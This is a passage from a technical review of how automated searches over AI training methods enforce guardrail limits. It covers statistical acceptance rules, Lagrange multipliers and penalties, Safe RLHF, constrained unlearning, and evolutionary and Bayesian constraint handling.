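ZayxShawn compared this rule, PACE, with greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the measured score. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models, and each decision used up to 40 reused questions. In one experiment, the agent's prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction that a good edit could remove. Greedy acceptance accepted three or more changes per run on average, and 30% to 42% of them didn't help on a separate set of 120 questions. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. When no large improvement was available and the agents' answers varied at random,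 greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted fewer than one.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so the main benefit came from requiring evidence at all before accepting a change. Early stopping mostly saved effort. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance in one comparison. PACE also missed some real progress when the available gain was smaller, capturing an average of 14 points out of about 18.

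PACE tests whether a candidate is better, so it doesn't enforce a guardrail. Hamm and Zhang list it among the rules with no limit on what any single category may lose. But the betting game adapts easily. Let d be 1 if only the candidate is right, −1 if only the starting model is right, and 0 otherwise. After each question, multiply the stake by

1 + λ(d + δ)

where δ is the acceptable loss and λ is the size of the bet. If the true loss is δ or more, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the 1 in 20 guarantee still holds.

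The number of questions a candidate needs to pass depends on the size of the bet. With 10% of answers changed, a two-point margin and a bet of λ = 0.2, an unchanged candidate needs about 1,500 questions on average, close to the size of the fixed exam calculated above. A candidate that has actually gained two points needs about 500. With PACE's published bet of one half, the unchanged candidate's stake would tend to shrink, and the candidate would usually never pass. The team can abandon a hopeless candidate at any point without raising the risk of a false pass.

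This guarantee, like the strict rule's, covers only a single candidate. ZayxShawn makes the same point about PACE, where false acceptances can still add up across many candidates that offer no improvement.

### Separate bounds for gains and losses

A gate that also checks the safety score has two things to establish, and they need different comparisons. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a rule that applies the strict standard to both. For each metric, it computes a lower bound L on the candidate's true change and accepts the candidate if

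L ≥ g for at least one objective, and L ≥ −δ for every guardrail metric

Here g is the smallest gain worth having. The rule compares each candidate with the current version on objectives and with a fixed reference on guardrail metrics, so small guardrail losses can't accumulate unnoticed. Every candidate gets fresh test questions after its design is final.

The lower bound is the measured change minus two allowances, one for sampling noise and one for the judge's possible bias in the candidate's favor. The team estimates the second allowance by comparing the judge with a more trusted procedure, such as human graders, on a separate sample. The chance of error allowed for each test is inversely proportional to the square of the candidate's place in the sequence. These chances add up to at most 5% however many candidates are tested, so the team doesn't need to know the number in advance, as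 it would with Bonferroni's correction.

Lonkar also uses a third verdict, "inconclusive", for a candidate that neither passes nor shows a real loss. The system treats this verdict as a rejection, but researchers can see from the label that the candidate might have passed a longer test.

This protection needs a lot of data. The sampling allowance is √(2 ln(1/e)/n), where e is the allowed chance of error and n is the number of questions. With one objective, one guardrail metric and a two-point margin, the first candidate must answer about 24,000 questions before the allowance is smaller than the margin. The 200th would need about 77,000. The bound is this wide because it holds for any pattern of differences between two models and doesn't take into account that most answers stay the same. A paired test relies on a normal approximation instead and needs about 1,550 questions for a single candidate.

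Lonkar tested the rule only in a simulation, with ten candidates in each of 3,000 searches per setting. When the judge overstated gains by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a version without the judge correction accepted a harmful candidate, meaning one that did worse on the objective, in 2,997 searches. The full rule never did. With 5,000 questions and 5,000 judge checks for each candidate and metric, the full rule accepted between 53% and 76% of the good candidates. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them. The simulation supports correcting a biased judge, but it doesn't test the guardrail half of the rule, because every candidate left the guardrail metric unchanged and the acceptable loss was 20 points.

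Hamm and Zhang instead use a plain pass rule for each category and account for noise in the guarantee. With 1,200 questions per category, noise added 14 points to the maximum loss they could guarantee. To guarantee a maximum loss of 5 points with the same questions, they would have to require a measured gain of 9. Under any rule, a team has to allow for noise by accepting a larger possible loss, setting a stricter threshold or using more questions.

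### Do stricter rules make for a better search?

There is good evidence against making every decision strict. In their pre-registered study, Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three alternatives over complete searches:

- a one-sided paired test at the 5% level
- select then confirm, which picked a winner on half the questions and required it to win on the other half too
- a calibrated rule that used an earlier pilot study to estimate how often a proposed change really helps

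The table gives the true gain over the starting instruction, in percentage points, for searches with 16 questions. Each figure is an average of eight runs.

| Task and model size | Greedy | Paired test | Select then confirm | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type, 1.5 billion parameters | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Sorting questions by type, 7 billion | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
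| Sorting bank customers' messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| School maths, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes adopted, all 32 runs | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| Adopted changes that did harm | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. Select then confirm ended 1.6 points behind it on average and the calibrated rule 2.1 points behind, though neither difference was statistically significant. The paired test missed most of the available gain on the first task. Hu and Tang therefore don't recommend these rules as a general remedy for reusing the same questions.

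The paired test fails on 16 questions because it needs at least five disagreements between the two versions to reach the 5% level, and they often disagree only two or three times. With 64 questions, it adopted 28 changes, 5 of them harmful, while greedy acceptance adopted 111, 34 of them harmful. The paired test still finished about four and six points behind on sorting questions by type, but almost four points ahead on school maths.

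These results also somewhat weaken the case for PACE. ZayxShawn found that greedy acceptance lowered the smallest model's true accuracy by 4.9 points. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their early runs, but it didn't recur in the pre-registered ones. They tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions, so their study doesn't show how it would perform over a whole search.

For a guardrail, though, the search's final accuracy is the wrong measure of a pass rule. Hu and Tang applied their rules to the same score that the search was meant to raise. On that score, a harmful change loses a few points that a later change can win back, and missing an improvement is as bad as accepting an equally large mistake. Greedy acceptance can therefore do well even if more than a quarter of the changes it accepts do harm. But if the winner breaks a guardrail's limit, the search has failed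 at that part of its task, however high the safety score is.

The lesson that does carry over is that the search stops making progress if every candidate must prove on a short exam that it meets the limit. A reasonable design uses the plain rule during the search and saves the strict rule for a few finalists, with fresh questions and a margin the team fixed beforehand. The plain rule will let agents build on some methods that break the limit, so the finalists should include candidates with more slack as well as those with the highest safety scores. Otherwise, all the finalists may fail the final test.

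## Enforcing the limit with penalties and Lagrange multipliers

Pass rules are applied to a model after it has finished training. A training method can also take the limit into account during training, by subtracting a penalty for losses on the guardrail metric from the safety score. The right penalty brings the model close to the limit in a single training run, so fewer runs end in rejection, but it is hard to find.

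### A fixed penalty

The simplest version charges the same price for every point of loss. Training then maximises

S(d) − w × d

where d is the number of exam points lost and w is the penalty weight. Take the earlier curve, S(d) = 1 − e^(−d/4), with a limit of 5 points. Training gives up exam points until the next bit of loss adds less safety than it costs. This happens where the slope of the curve equals w, at d = −4 ln(4w).

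| Penalty weight w | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam points lost, d | 6.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Safety score, S | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

With a penalty weight of 0.10, training stops at 3.7 points, which is 1.3 below the limit and gives up 0.11 of safety. With a weight of 0.05, it continues to 6.4 and breaks the limit. Stopping at the limit of 5 takes a weight of about 0.072, which is the slope of the curve there, and nobody knows that slope before training. The weight also doesn't transfer well. It becomes 7.2 if the team reports safety in percent instead of as a fraction, and a different training method will have a different curve.

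Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for requirements a team can't compromise on. In one of their examples, at least half of a neural network's parameters must be zero. Finding a suitable penalty weight took seven full training runs, two to bracket it and five to narrow the range. They also argue that a penalty weight hides the requirement. Raising a limit from 5 points to 6 visibly changes the specification, but lowering a weight from 0.07 to 0.06 has a similar effect and looks like routine tuning.

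### Adjusting the price during training

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that changes in response to the measured loss. With a limit of 5 points, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(d − 5))

where η is now a step size, not a tolerance. The price rises when the loss is over the limit and falls when there is slack, but never below zero. Suppose λ starts at 0.05, η is 0.01, and the model trains to completion at each price.

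| Step | Price λ | Exam points lost, d | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 6.4 | +0.014 |
| 2 | 0.064 | 5.4 | +0.004 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 5.2 | +0.002 |

The next value of λ, 0.070, gives a loss of 5.1, and further updates bring the loss closer to 5 without anyone having to calculate the slope. Real training alternates small changes to the model with small changes to λ, so the whole process fits into one run instead of requiring a fully trained model for each value of λ.

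A penalty weight determines where training ends up, so it is much harder to choose than a step size for the multiplier, which mostly affects how fast training gets there. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, as penalty weights and as step sizes. None of the weights produced an average of 70%: the 14 smallest reached at most 54%, and the six largest gave 75% or more. Fifteen of the step sizes did, and the other five were too small for the multiplier to rise enough in the time allowed. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the weight that came closest. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a weight that worked.

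The updates added about 5% to training time in this experiment and under 2% in the one on zeroed parameters. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no model can meet the limit.

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term, so that training maximises

S(d) − λ(d − 5) − (ρ/2) × max(0, d − 5)²

The new term is zero within the limit. Beyond it, the penalty on each further point of loss rises by ρ (rho) for every point of violation, even before λ is updated. With λ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, the model in the example loses 5.3 points instead of 6.4. If ρ is also the step size for λ, the next two models lose 5.1 and 5.0. The quadratic term can't replace the multiplier, because it adds almost no penalty for a small violation. With λ fixed at zero, the model would lose 6.1 points.

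### Oscillation and overshoot

If the step size in the example is 0.04 instead of 0.01, the first update more than doubles the multiplier, to 0.108, and the loss drops to 3.4 points. The next update cuts the multiplier to about 0.04, and the loss rises to 7.1 points. The swings grow until the loss alternates between 8.3 and 1.7 points. Using a smaller step size prevents this oscillation.

When the model changes only slightly between updates, overshoot has a different cause. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, studied simulated robots that earned rewards for reaching goals and incurred costs for touching hazards. They point out that λ is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is too high, and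 the cost drops well below the limit before λ comes back down.

Engineers know this behaviour from controllers that act only on a running total. The standard remedy is a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), which Stooke and colleagues applied to the multiplier:

λ = max(0, K_I × running total + K_P × current violation + K_D × latest increase in cost)

Each of the three constants sets the strength of one term. The middle term responds to the current violation and turns negative once the cost is within the limit. The last term raises the multiplier while the cost is climbing, even before it reaches the limit. In tests with a four-legged robot, adding the middle term damped the swings at all four cost limits tested. It also reduced total violations across a wide range of K_I in all four environments compared. Raising K_I alone also removed the swings, but the multiplier then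 jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward.

But *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different way of keeping robots safe, found no significant difference between the PID version and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. In a task with a simulated car, the PID version had a lower average safety cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). In another task, none of the multiplier methods converged.

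The quadratic term of the augmented Lagrangian also damps oscillations. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that the augmented Lagrangian method is equivalent to a controller with the proportional and integral terms of PID if the model and the multiplier each take one gradient step at a time. Most deep learning works this way, so a team using one method probably doesn't need the other. Outside that setting, the paper recommends the augmented Lagrangian.

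### When only the average meets the limit

In the example with the oversized step, λ returns to the same value every two steps, so its rises and falls cancel and the average loss over each pair of steps is exactly 5 points. But the team keeps only one model, which has lost either 8.3 or 1.7 points.

Many of the theoretical guarantees for multipliers are averages of this kind. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that they hold in expectation for a version picked at random from the training run, not for the version that a team deploys. In its demonstration, a standard method kept oscillating while an alternative called dual descent converged to zero violation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) raises the same problem for language models and addresses it by computing a look-ahead version of both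 the model and the multiplier before each real update. This damps the oscillation that arises as each adjusts to the other.

A simpler remedy is to save several versions from late in the run and test each one. But each is another candidate for the gate, so the team needs to correct for multiple tests, as in any other search.

Averaging a harm score over prompts can also let safe responses offset harmful ones. Suppose the score is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones, and the limit on its average is zero. A model that scores −1 on nine prompts and +3 on the tenth averages −0.6, so it meets the limit even though one response in ten is harmful.

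*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) prevents this by counting only the positive part of each score. The average in the example becomes +0.3, which is over the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising until the harmful response is gone. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a chance constraint, which limits how often violations happen instead of their average size. Its main algorithm and a simpler multiplier-based version were within 0.02 of each other on usefulness in all three tasks, but the multiplier version caused more harm on two of them, news classification and school maths. The main algorithm needs more computation because it makes a separate pass through the model to compute the constraint's gradient.

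### Proxies, noise and new questions

An exam score can't guide training directly. Training adjusts a model's parameters based on how a tiny change to each would affect a score, and a tiny change usually leaves every exam answer unchanged. The slope of the exam score is therefore zero almost everywhere, and adding a penalty for lost exam points has no effect on how training adjusts the parameters.

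The usual solution is a smooth proxy such as cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the right answer. But a model can meet a limit on the proxy and still fall below the required exam accuracy. If it becomes more confident on easy questions while the probability it gives the right answer slips from 51% to 49% on close ones, its average loss may not change even though its accuracy drops.

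*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) uses both measures. The model trains on the proxy, but the multiplier is updated using the real constraint. If accuracy has dropped six points and the limit is five, λ rises regardless of the proxy's value, and training puts more weight on the proxy until accuracy recovers. This can work only if improving the proxy eventually improves the exam score. The model and the multiplier also no longer have exactly opposite objectives, which makes the theory harder. According to the paper, one can't expect to find a standard equilibrium efficiently.

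Updates to the multiplier also rely on noisy estimates. If each update measures accuracy on 32 questions, the standard error for a model that gets 60% right is 8.7 points. With η = 0.01, an error of that size moves λ by 0.087, which is more than the 0.072 where it should settle. A smaller step size or a moving average over many batches reduces these fluctuations but makes λ slower to react. Ramirez and colleagues list the fluctuations among the approach's unsolved problems.

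Even a multiplier that works perfectly leaves the model at the limit, where it would fail the strict pass rule 95% of the time. A team that plans to apply that rule should train to a tighter limit, for instance 3 points when the real limit is 5.

A model can also meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same problem. It helps to compute the violation on questions held out from training, and to use a third, separate set of questions for the gate.

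### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of a multiplier in language-model safety, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), maximizes helpfulness subject to a limit on harm, which reverses the usual roles. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions. Dai, Pan and colleagues asked people to judge helpfulness and harm separately, then trained a model to predict each kind of judgment. The harm model gives positive scores to harmful responses and negative scores to safe ones.

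Safe RLHF aimed for every response to have a harm score of zero or below. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so the paper limited the average score instead and added a constant to make the limit stricter. It updated the Lagrange multiplier using a moving average of the harm score.

To test whether adjusting the multiplier during training helped, Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adjusted multiplier. They tested no weights between 2 and 5, so the experiment shows that a coarse search for a fixed weight can fail, but doesn't rule out that some fixed weight would do as well.

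Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. The multiplier wasn't the only cause of this improvement, because each round also collected new human judgments, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to break the model. The limit was only as reliable as the harm model, which labelled about 85% of responses correctly as safe or harmful in those two rounds.

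Later work has changed most parts of this design. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that requires the harm limit to hold with high confidence and another that replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost as the model generates a response.

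### Unlearning with a limit on lost knowledge

Unlearning is closer to the searches discussed so far, because the limit protects what the model should still know. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, minimise a measure of how much the model remembers of the material it should forget, while allowing its loss on the material it should keep to exceed the original model's by at most a chosen percentage. Their method, PDU, starts with a warm-up using a fixed multiplier, then alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier.

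On TOFU, a benchmark of invented author biographies, PDU raised the forgetting score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.083 to 0.914 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its general usefulness score from 0.660 to 0.680. Models trained with rival methods forgot less and were less useful. However, Entesari and colleagues used a fixed weight of 1 for every rival instead of tuning it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-chosen penalty would have done.

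On news articles, a 7-billion-parameter model forgot more with PDU than with any other method tested, but its score on the articles it was meant to retain fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of any method. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the same score rose slightly. The limit applied to the cross-entropy loss, not this score, so it didn't directly rule out such a drop.

In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) found that PDU's loss on the retained material kept oscillating. Their method uses an augmented Lagrangian in which λ rises ten times as fast after a violation as it falls when there is slack of the same size, so λ stays high for a long time after a violation. This also creates a safety margin when the measurements are noisy. If the noise is normally distributed, λ stops rising only when the average loss is about 0.9 noise standard deviations below the limit.

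| Composite score on news articles (0 to 1) | PDU | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 0.577 | 0.544 |
| Four times as much to forget | 0.005 | 0.523 or higher |
| After two rounds of unlearning | 0.02 | 0.523 or higher |

PDU was ahead on the standard test and on two of the three TOFU tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it collapsed under heavier use. The lopsided update may not be the main reason BLADE held up, because BLADE also trains only a small add-on to the model, repairs retained knowledge before each step of forgetting, and stops training the model to forget any word it has already forgotten well enough.

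Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed these parts one at a time in single runs on the Harry Potter books. Without the multiplier and the quadratic term, the composite score fell from 0.823 to 0.233 because the model lost most of what it should have kept. The score fell further, to 0.160, when they kept the constraint but replaced their measure of forgetting with gradient ascent, the method that the SemEval organisers had wanted to keep out. Gradient ascent rewards further forgetting without limit, so it can overwhelm the penalty for lost knowledge.

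### The case for a plain penalty

A fixed weight is better when the guardrail is a preference rather than a requirement. A team that values an exam point at 0.10 of safety wants to stop at 3.7, but a multiplier would take the result to 5. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and also grant that penalties need no new machinery and often give acceptable results after moderate tuning. A multiplier may need damping, which adds settings to tune.

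Their criticism doesn't extend to penalties that charge only for the part of the loss beyond the limit:

S(d) − w × max(0, d − 5)

In the worked example, any weight above 0.072 makes the model stop at exactly 5 points. The penalty applies only to loss beyond the limit, where each extra point adds more penalty than it gains. The team therefore needs only a large enough weight, rather than exactly the right one. The weight is also fixed, so it can't oscillate as a multiplier can. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) likewise uses a fixed penalty to make language models safer.

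A weight that is too small still fails, and 0.05 leads to 6.4 points as before. A very large weight makes training unstable because the penalty switches on abruptly at the limit. With noisy measurements, a batch of questions that shows a violation by chance incurs the full penalty, while a batch that shows slack gets no offsetting reward, so a large weight can keep the model well short of the limit.

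## Enforcing the limit by rejecting candidates

A search can also enforce a limit from outside the training process. In the simplest version, it scores each finished candidate and discards any that fail the gate. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this the death penalty, and Chen and colleagues' loop uses it. The filter needs no penalty weight, and it can use exam scores directly because it doesn't need to calculate their slope.

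Some searches apply the filter only when choosing the final answer. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a language model proposes 64 control programs for a mobile network, and the search returns the valid program with the highest score.

More elaborate filters differ mainly in how they treat candidates that fail. Suppose the exam limit is 57 and a search has scored five candidates.

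| Candidate | Safety score | Exam score | Points below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 55 | 59.0 | 0 |
| J | 62 | 57.5 | 0 |
| K | 80 | 56.0 | 1 |
| L | 70 | 55.0 | 2 |
| M | 95 | 31.0 | 26 |

The simplest filter keeps candidates H and J and returns J. It rejects K, which missed the limit by one point, just as it rejects M, which missed it by 26.

### Feasibility first

Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed ranking the failed candidates instead of discarding them. A genetic algorithm picks pairs of candidates at random and keeps the winner of each pair as a parent for the next generation. Deb's rules decide who wins:

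1. If both candidates meet the limit, the one with the better objective wins.
2. If only one meets the limit, that one wins.
3. If neither meets the limit, the one with the smaller violation wins.

These rules rank the example candidates in the order J, H, K, L, M. The method never weighs safety points against exam points, so it needs no penalty weight. If there are several limits, Deb rescales the violations to make them comparable and adds them up.

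The third rule guides the search before it has found anything feasible. In one of Deb's test problems, only about 0.7% of the search space was feasible. A random starting population of 50 would contain no feasible candidate about 70% of the time, so the simplest filter would have nothing to keep. Under Deb's rules, all 50 runs found a feasible solution, and 58% of them came within 1% of the best possible objective value. An older method with a penalty weight of 1 found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs.

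When feasible candidates always rank first, the first one to appear beats everything else, and its descendants can take over the population. Deb saw this happen with large fixed penalties, which favour feasible candidates just as heavily. On a welded-beam design problem, every run with a large penalty found a feasible design, but in most runs the best one was more than 50% worse than the optimum. Deb's remedy is to compare two feasible candidates only if they are similar, so that different designs can survive. A safety search could do something like this by keeping the best candidate from each family of training methods.

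### Stochastic ranking

Deb's rules place K below H, even though K is 25 points safer and only one exam point short. If a small repair could recover that point, K would be the more useful parent. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, let candidates like K win some of the time:

1. Put the candidates in random order.
2. Go down the list, comparing each candidate with the next one.
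3. If both are feasible, put the one with the better objective first.
4. Otherwise, compare them on the objective with probability P and on the violation with probability 1 − P.
5. Repeat until a full pass changes nothing, or until there have been as many passes as candidates.

With P = 0, this becomes a feasibility-first ranking. Runarsson and Yao mainly used P = 0.45. The table below uses that value to rank H, K and J, starting in that order. For each comparison involving K, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the two by safety if the number is below 0.45.

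| Pass | Comparison | Random number | Decided by | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H and K | 0.30 | Safety | K, H, J |
| 1 | H and J | none needed | Safety | K, J, H |
| 2 | K and J | 0.80 | Violation | J, K, H |
| 2 | K and H | 0.20 | Safety | J, K, H |

If the third pass changes nothing, K finishes above H and is more likely to become a parent. With different random numbers, K could have finished first or last.

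Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 problems with 30 runs each. Setting P to 0 gave worse results on six problems and roughly the same on the other seven. One of the six had a feasible region that consisted of separate spheres, and a search that never keeps an infeasible candidate has trouble crossing the gaps between them. A slightly higher value, P = 0.475, improved most results, but on one problem only 6 of 30 runs found any feasible solution.

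In a safety search, this method would let M beat H in 45% of direct comparisons, and the team would waste time training variations on a ruined model. *A ranking-based evolutionary algorithm for constrained optimization problems* (Hu, Cheung and Wang, 2007) combines stochastic ranking with an "extended-feasible region", which also includes some infeasible candidates close to the limit. In the example, a region extending two points past the limit would include K and L but not M. In either version, the relaxed ranking should be used only to choose parents, and the final winner should still have to pass the gate.

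### Weighing the gain by the chance of passing

The methods so far rank candidates after testing them. Bayesian optimisation also predicts which untested candidate is most worth trying. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, which estimates the safety score and exam score of any new setting and how uncertain each estimate is. The search then repeats these steps:

1. For each possible setting, calculate the expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which it would beat the best feasible candidate so far. An outcome that doesn't beat it counts as zero.
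2. Multiply this by the probability that the setting meets the limit.
3. Test the setting with the highest product, add the result to the data and refit the model.

| Untested setting | Expected improvement in safety | Probability of meeting the limit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 0.90 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Strong | 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The search would test the medium setting next, even though it will probably fail, because the possible gain is large enough to justify the risk.

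Noise makes the first step harder because, when it's unclear which tested candidates are feasible, it's also unclear which score a new candidate has to beat. One shortcut is to count a candidate as feasible only if the model gives it at least a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, point out that this can make a search keep retesting a candidate with a good objective value until its probability of meeting the limit passes 95%. In their tests, a search that used similar shortcuts tended to cluster its proposals where the objective was good and feasibility was uncertain.

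Their alternative is to simulate many sets of true values that fit the noisy measurements, calculate the product for each set, and average the results. Suppose one candidate is certainly feasible with a safety score of 62, and another scores 80 but has only a 60% chance of being feasible. A new setting that would certainly be feasible and score 75 does not improve on the best feasible candidate in 60% of the simulations and improves on it by 13 points in the other 40%, so its expected improvement is 5.2 points.

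The method also handles a search that has found nothing feasible yet. It penalizes ending with no feasible solution, and a larger penalty makes the search concentrate more on settings that are likely to pass. When two settings are equally likely to pass, it picks the one with the better predicted objective.

Letham and colleagues compared this method with three others on four artificial problems, each repeated 100 times, and it did best or tied for best on each problem. They also used it at Facebook to adjust six settings of a system that ranks content. After they tested 31 initial configurations, the method proposed three more, all near the limit. One was feasible and beat both the existing system and all 31 initial configurations.

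Bayesian optimisation of this kind needs candidates that can be described by a few numbers, so it doesn't suit agents that write a new training method each time. A team could still use it to tune the best of those methods, for example by adjusting the training strength and the share of ordinary instructions in the data.

### The other "filter method"

"Filter method" has a different meaning in numerical optimisation, where Fletcher, Leyffer and Toint (2006), in *A Brief History of Filter Methods*, define a filter as a list of pairs, each with a violation and an objective value, in which no pair is at least as good as another on both measures. The algorithm accepts a new point if no pair on the list beats it in this way, then removes any pairs that the new point beats. Toint (2006), in *Filter methods*, describes this as replacing the question of which point is better with the question of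 which is worse.

In the example, the list would contain J, K and M. H drops out because J is safer and also has no violation, and L drops out because K is better on both measures. A new candidate with a safety score of 70 and a violation of half a point would join the list, since it is safer than J and has a smaller violation than K.

This kind of filter can accept candidates that a rejection filter would discard. It also caps the violation, though, and a cap of 10 points would exclude M. The full algorithm requires each new candidate to improve on the list by a small margin. If it can't find a useful next step, it temporarily ignores the objective and only reduces the violation. Fletcher first proposed the approach in 1996 to avoid choosing a penalty weight. Its convergence proofs assume smooth functions, so they don't apply to noisy exam scores, but the list is still a useful record of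 how much each extra point of violation would improve the objective.

### What a bare rejection hides

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, show that outright rejection gives a search little information. They studied searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the new version only if it scores higher. One task, a version of the Heilbronn triangle problem, was to place 11 points inside an equilateral triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. A score of 1 matches the best published result they used as a reference. If any point is outside the equilateral triangle, the evaluator rejects the whole arrangement and the program scores 0.

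The researchers describe two of their ten runs with the model Qwen3-8B in detail. In the first, generation 46 produced a program that scored 0.264. The program searched for points anywhere in a square containing the triangle and subtracted a flat penalty of 1,000 for each point outside the triangle. None of the run's remaining 466 generations improved on that score. They produced 465 programs that scored 0 and one that scored 0.258.

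The penalty was the same whether a point was barely outside the triangle or far away, so moving a point closer did not reduce it. Eleven random points in the square would all land inside the triangle only about once in 10,000 tries. The outer search also had no measure of how close a program came, because the evaluator rejected the program with a score of 0 whether it misplaced one point slightly or misplaced all eleven.

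The second run produced 42 invalid programs before its first valid one, which scored 0.245. The score then rose to 0.951 in 13 small steps. The final program passed the triangle's three edges to a standard optimiser as explicit constraints, so the optimiser could compute which way to move a point that was outside it.

Xing and colleagues blame the flat penalty for the failed run. But the successful program also started from 100 different arrangements and used a smoother version of the objective, so comparing one run of each can't show how much of the difference came from the constraints. The flat penalty was part of the program the language model wrote, and the evaluator was equally strict in both runs. The case is better evidence about how a search gets stuck than about which remedy works best.

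Some searches never find a candidate they can keep. On the same problem, two other search systems, OpenEvolve and CodeEvolve, produced no valid arrangement in any of their runs with Llama-3.1-8B, although each run made 512 calls to the model. A third system, ShinkaEvolve, averaged 0.15. Its instructions warned about arrangements with three points on a line, but it also differed from the other two in other ways. This also happens outside program search. In *Large Language Model Assisted Automated Algorithm Generation and Evolution via Meta-black-box optimization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared algorithms on a standard set of constrained test problems and report that 63.6% of all the results contained no feasible solution.

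In a safety search with a relative limit, the untrained model always meets the limit because it has lost nothing. A fixed limit doesn't guarantee an acceptable starting point, and the smaller SemEval model is an example.

The more common problem for a safety search is losing a good method that falls just outside the limit. In Chen and colleagues' search, the Qwen2.5-72B submission outscored the winner but narrowly failed the over-refusal gate. Their loop partly avoids this problem because an agent can still find a rejected method on the shared forum and repair it.

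### Near misses and broken candidates

Current program-search systems handle failed candidates differently, and the right approach depends on why the candidate failed. *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining* (2026) describes a search for investment formulas that checks each formula for errors, duplicates and broken constraints before testing it on data. Formulas that fail these checks never enter the family tree from which the search picks parents, and they don't use its budget for full evaluations. This makes sense for a formula that won't run, since it has no performance to measure.

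*Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) describes EvolRepair, a system that keeps partly working programs. It ranks them mainly by the share of tests they pass, so a program that passes nine out of ten tests ranks above one that passes two. It can also show the language model the faulty programs, their test results and a structured description of what went wrong.

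A model that misses an exam limit by one point is more like EvolRepair's partly working programs than a formula that won't run. The evaluator should return the signed distance from each limit (−1.0 for K and −26.0 for M) so that the search can choose models that narrowly miss as parents. If the untrained model scored 60, the distance would also show that K needs to recover only a quarter of the points it lost to meet the limit.

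Quick checks reduce the effort spent on candidates that have no chance of meeting the limit. Chen and colleagues' code monitor does this before training, and a short exam can do the same afterwards. With 50 questions and a cut-off of 45%, a model with a true accuracy of 31% would fail about 98% of the time, while one at the limit of 57% would pass about 96% of the time. The cut-off has to be this lenient because a stricter one would reject many feasible candidates before they took the full exam.

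A team can also run the guardrail tests first and skip the safety benchmarks for any candidate that fails. Deb recommends this order, arguing that nobody needs to know the cost of a design they can't build. If the benchmarks take 20 minutes and half the candidates fail, this order saves an average of 10 minutes per candidate. But the team then has no safety scores for rejected candidates and can't see how much safety improvement the limit rules out. Chen and colleagues could compare the best passing and best rejected scores only because they had both. A compromise is to skip the safety benchmarks only for candidates that miss the limit by a wide margin.

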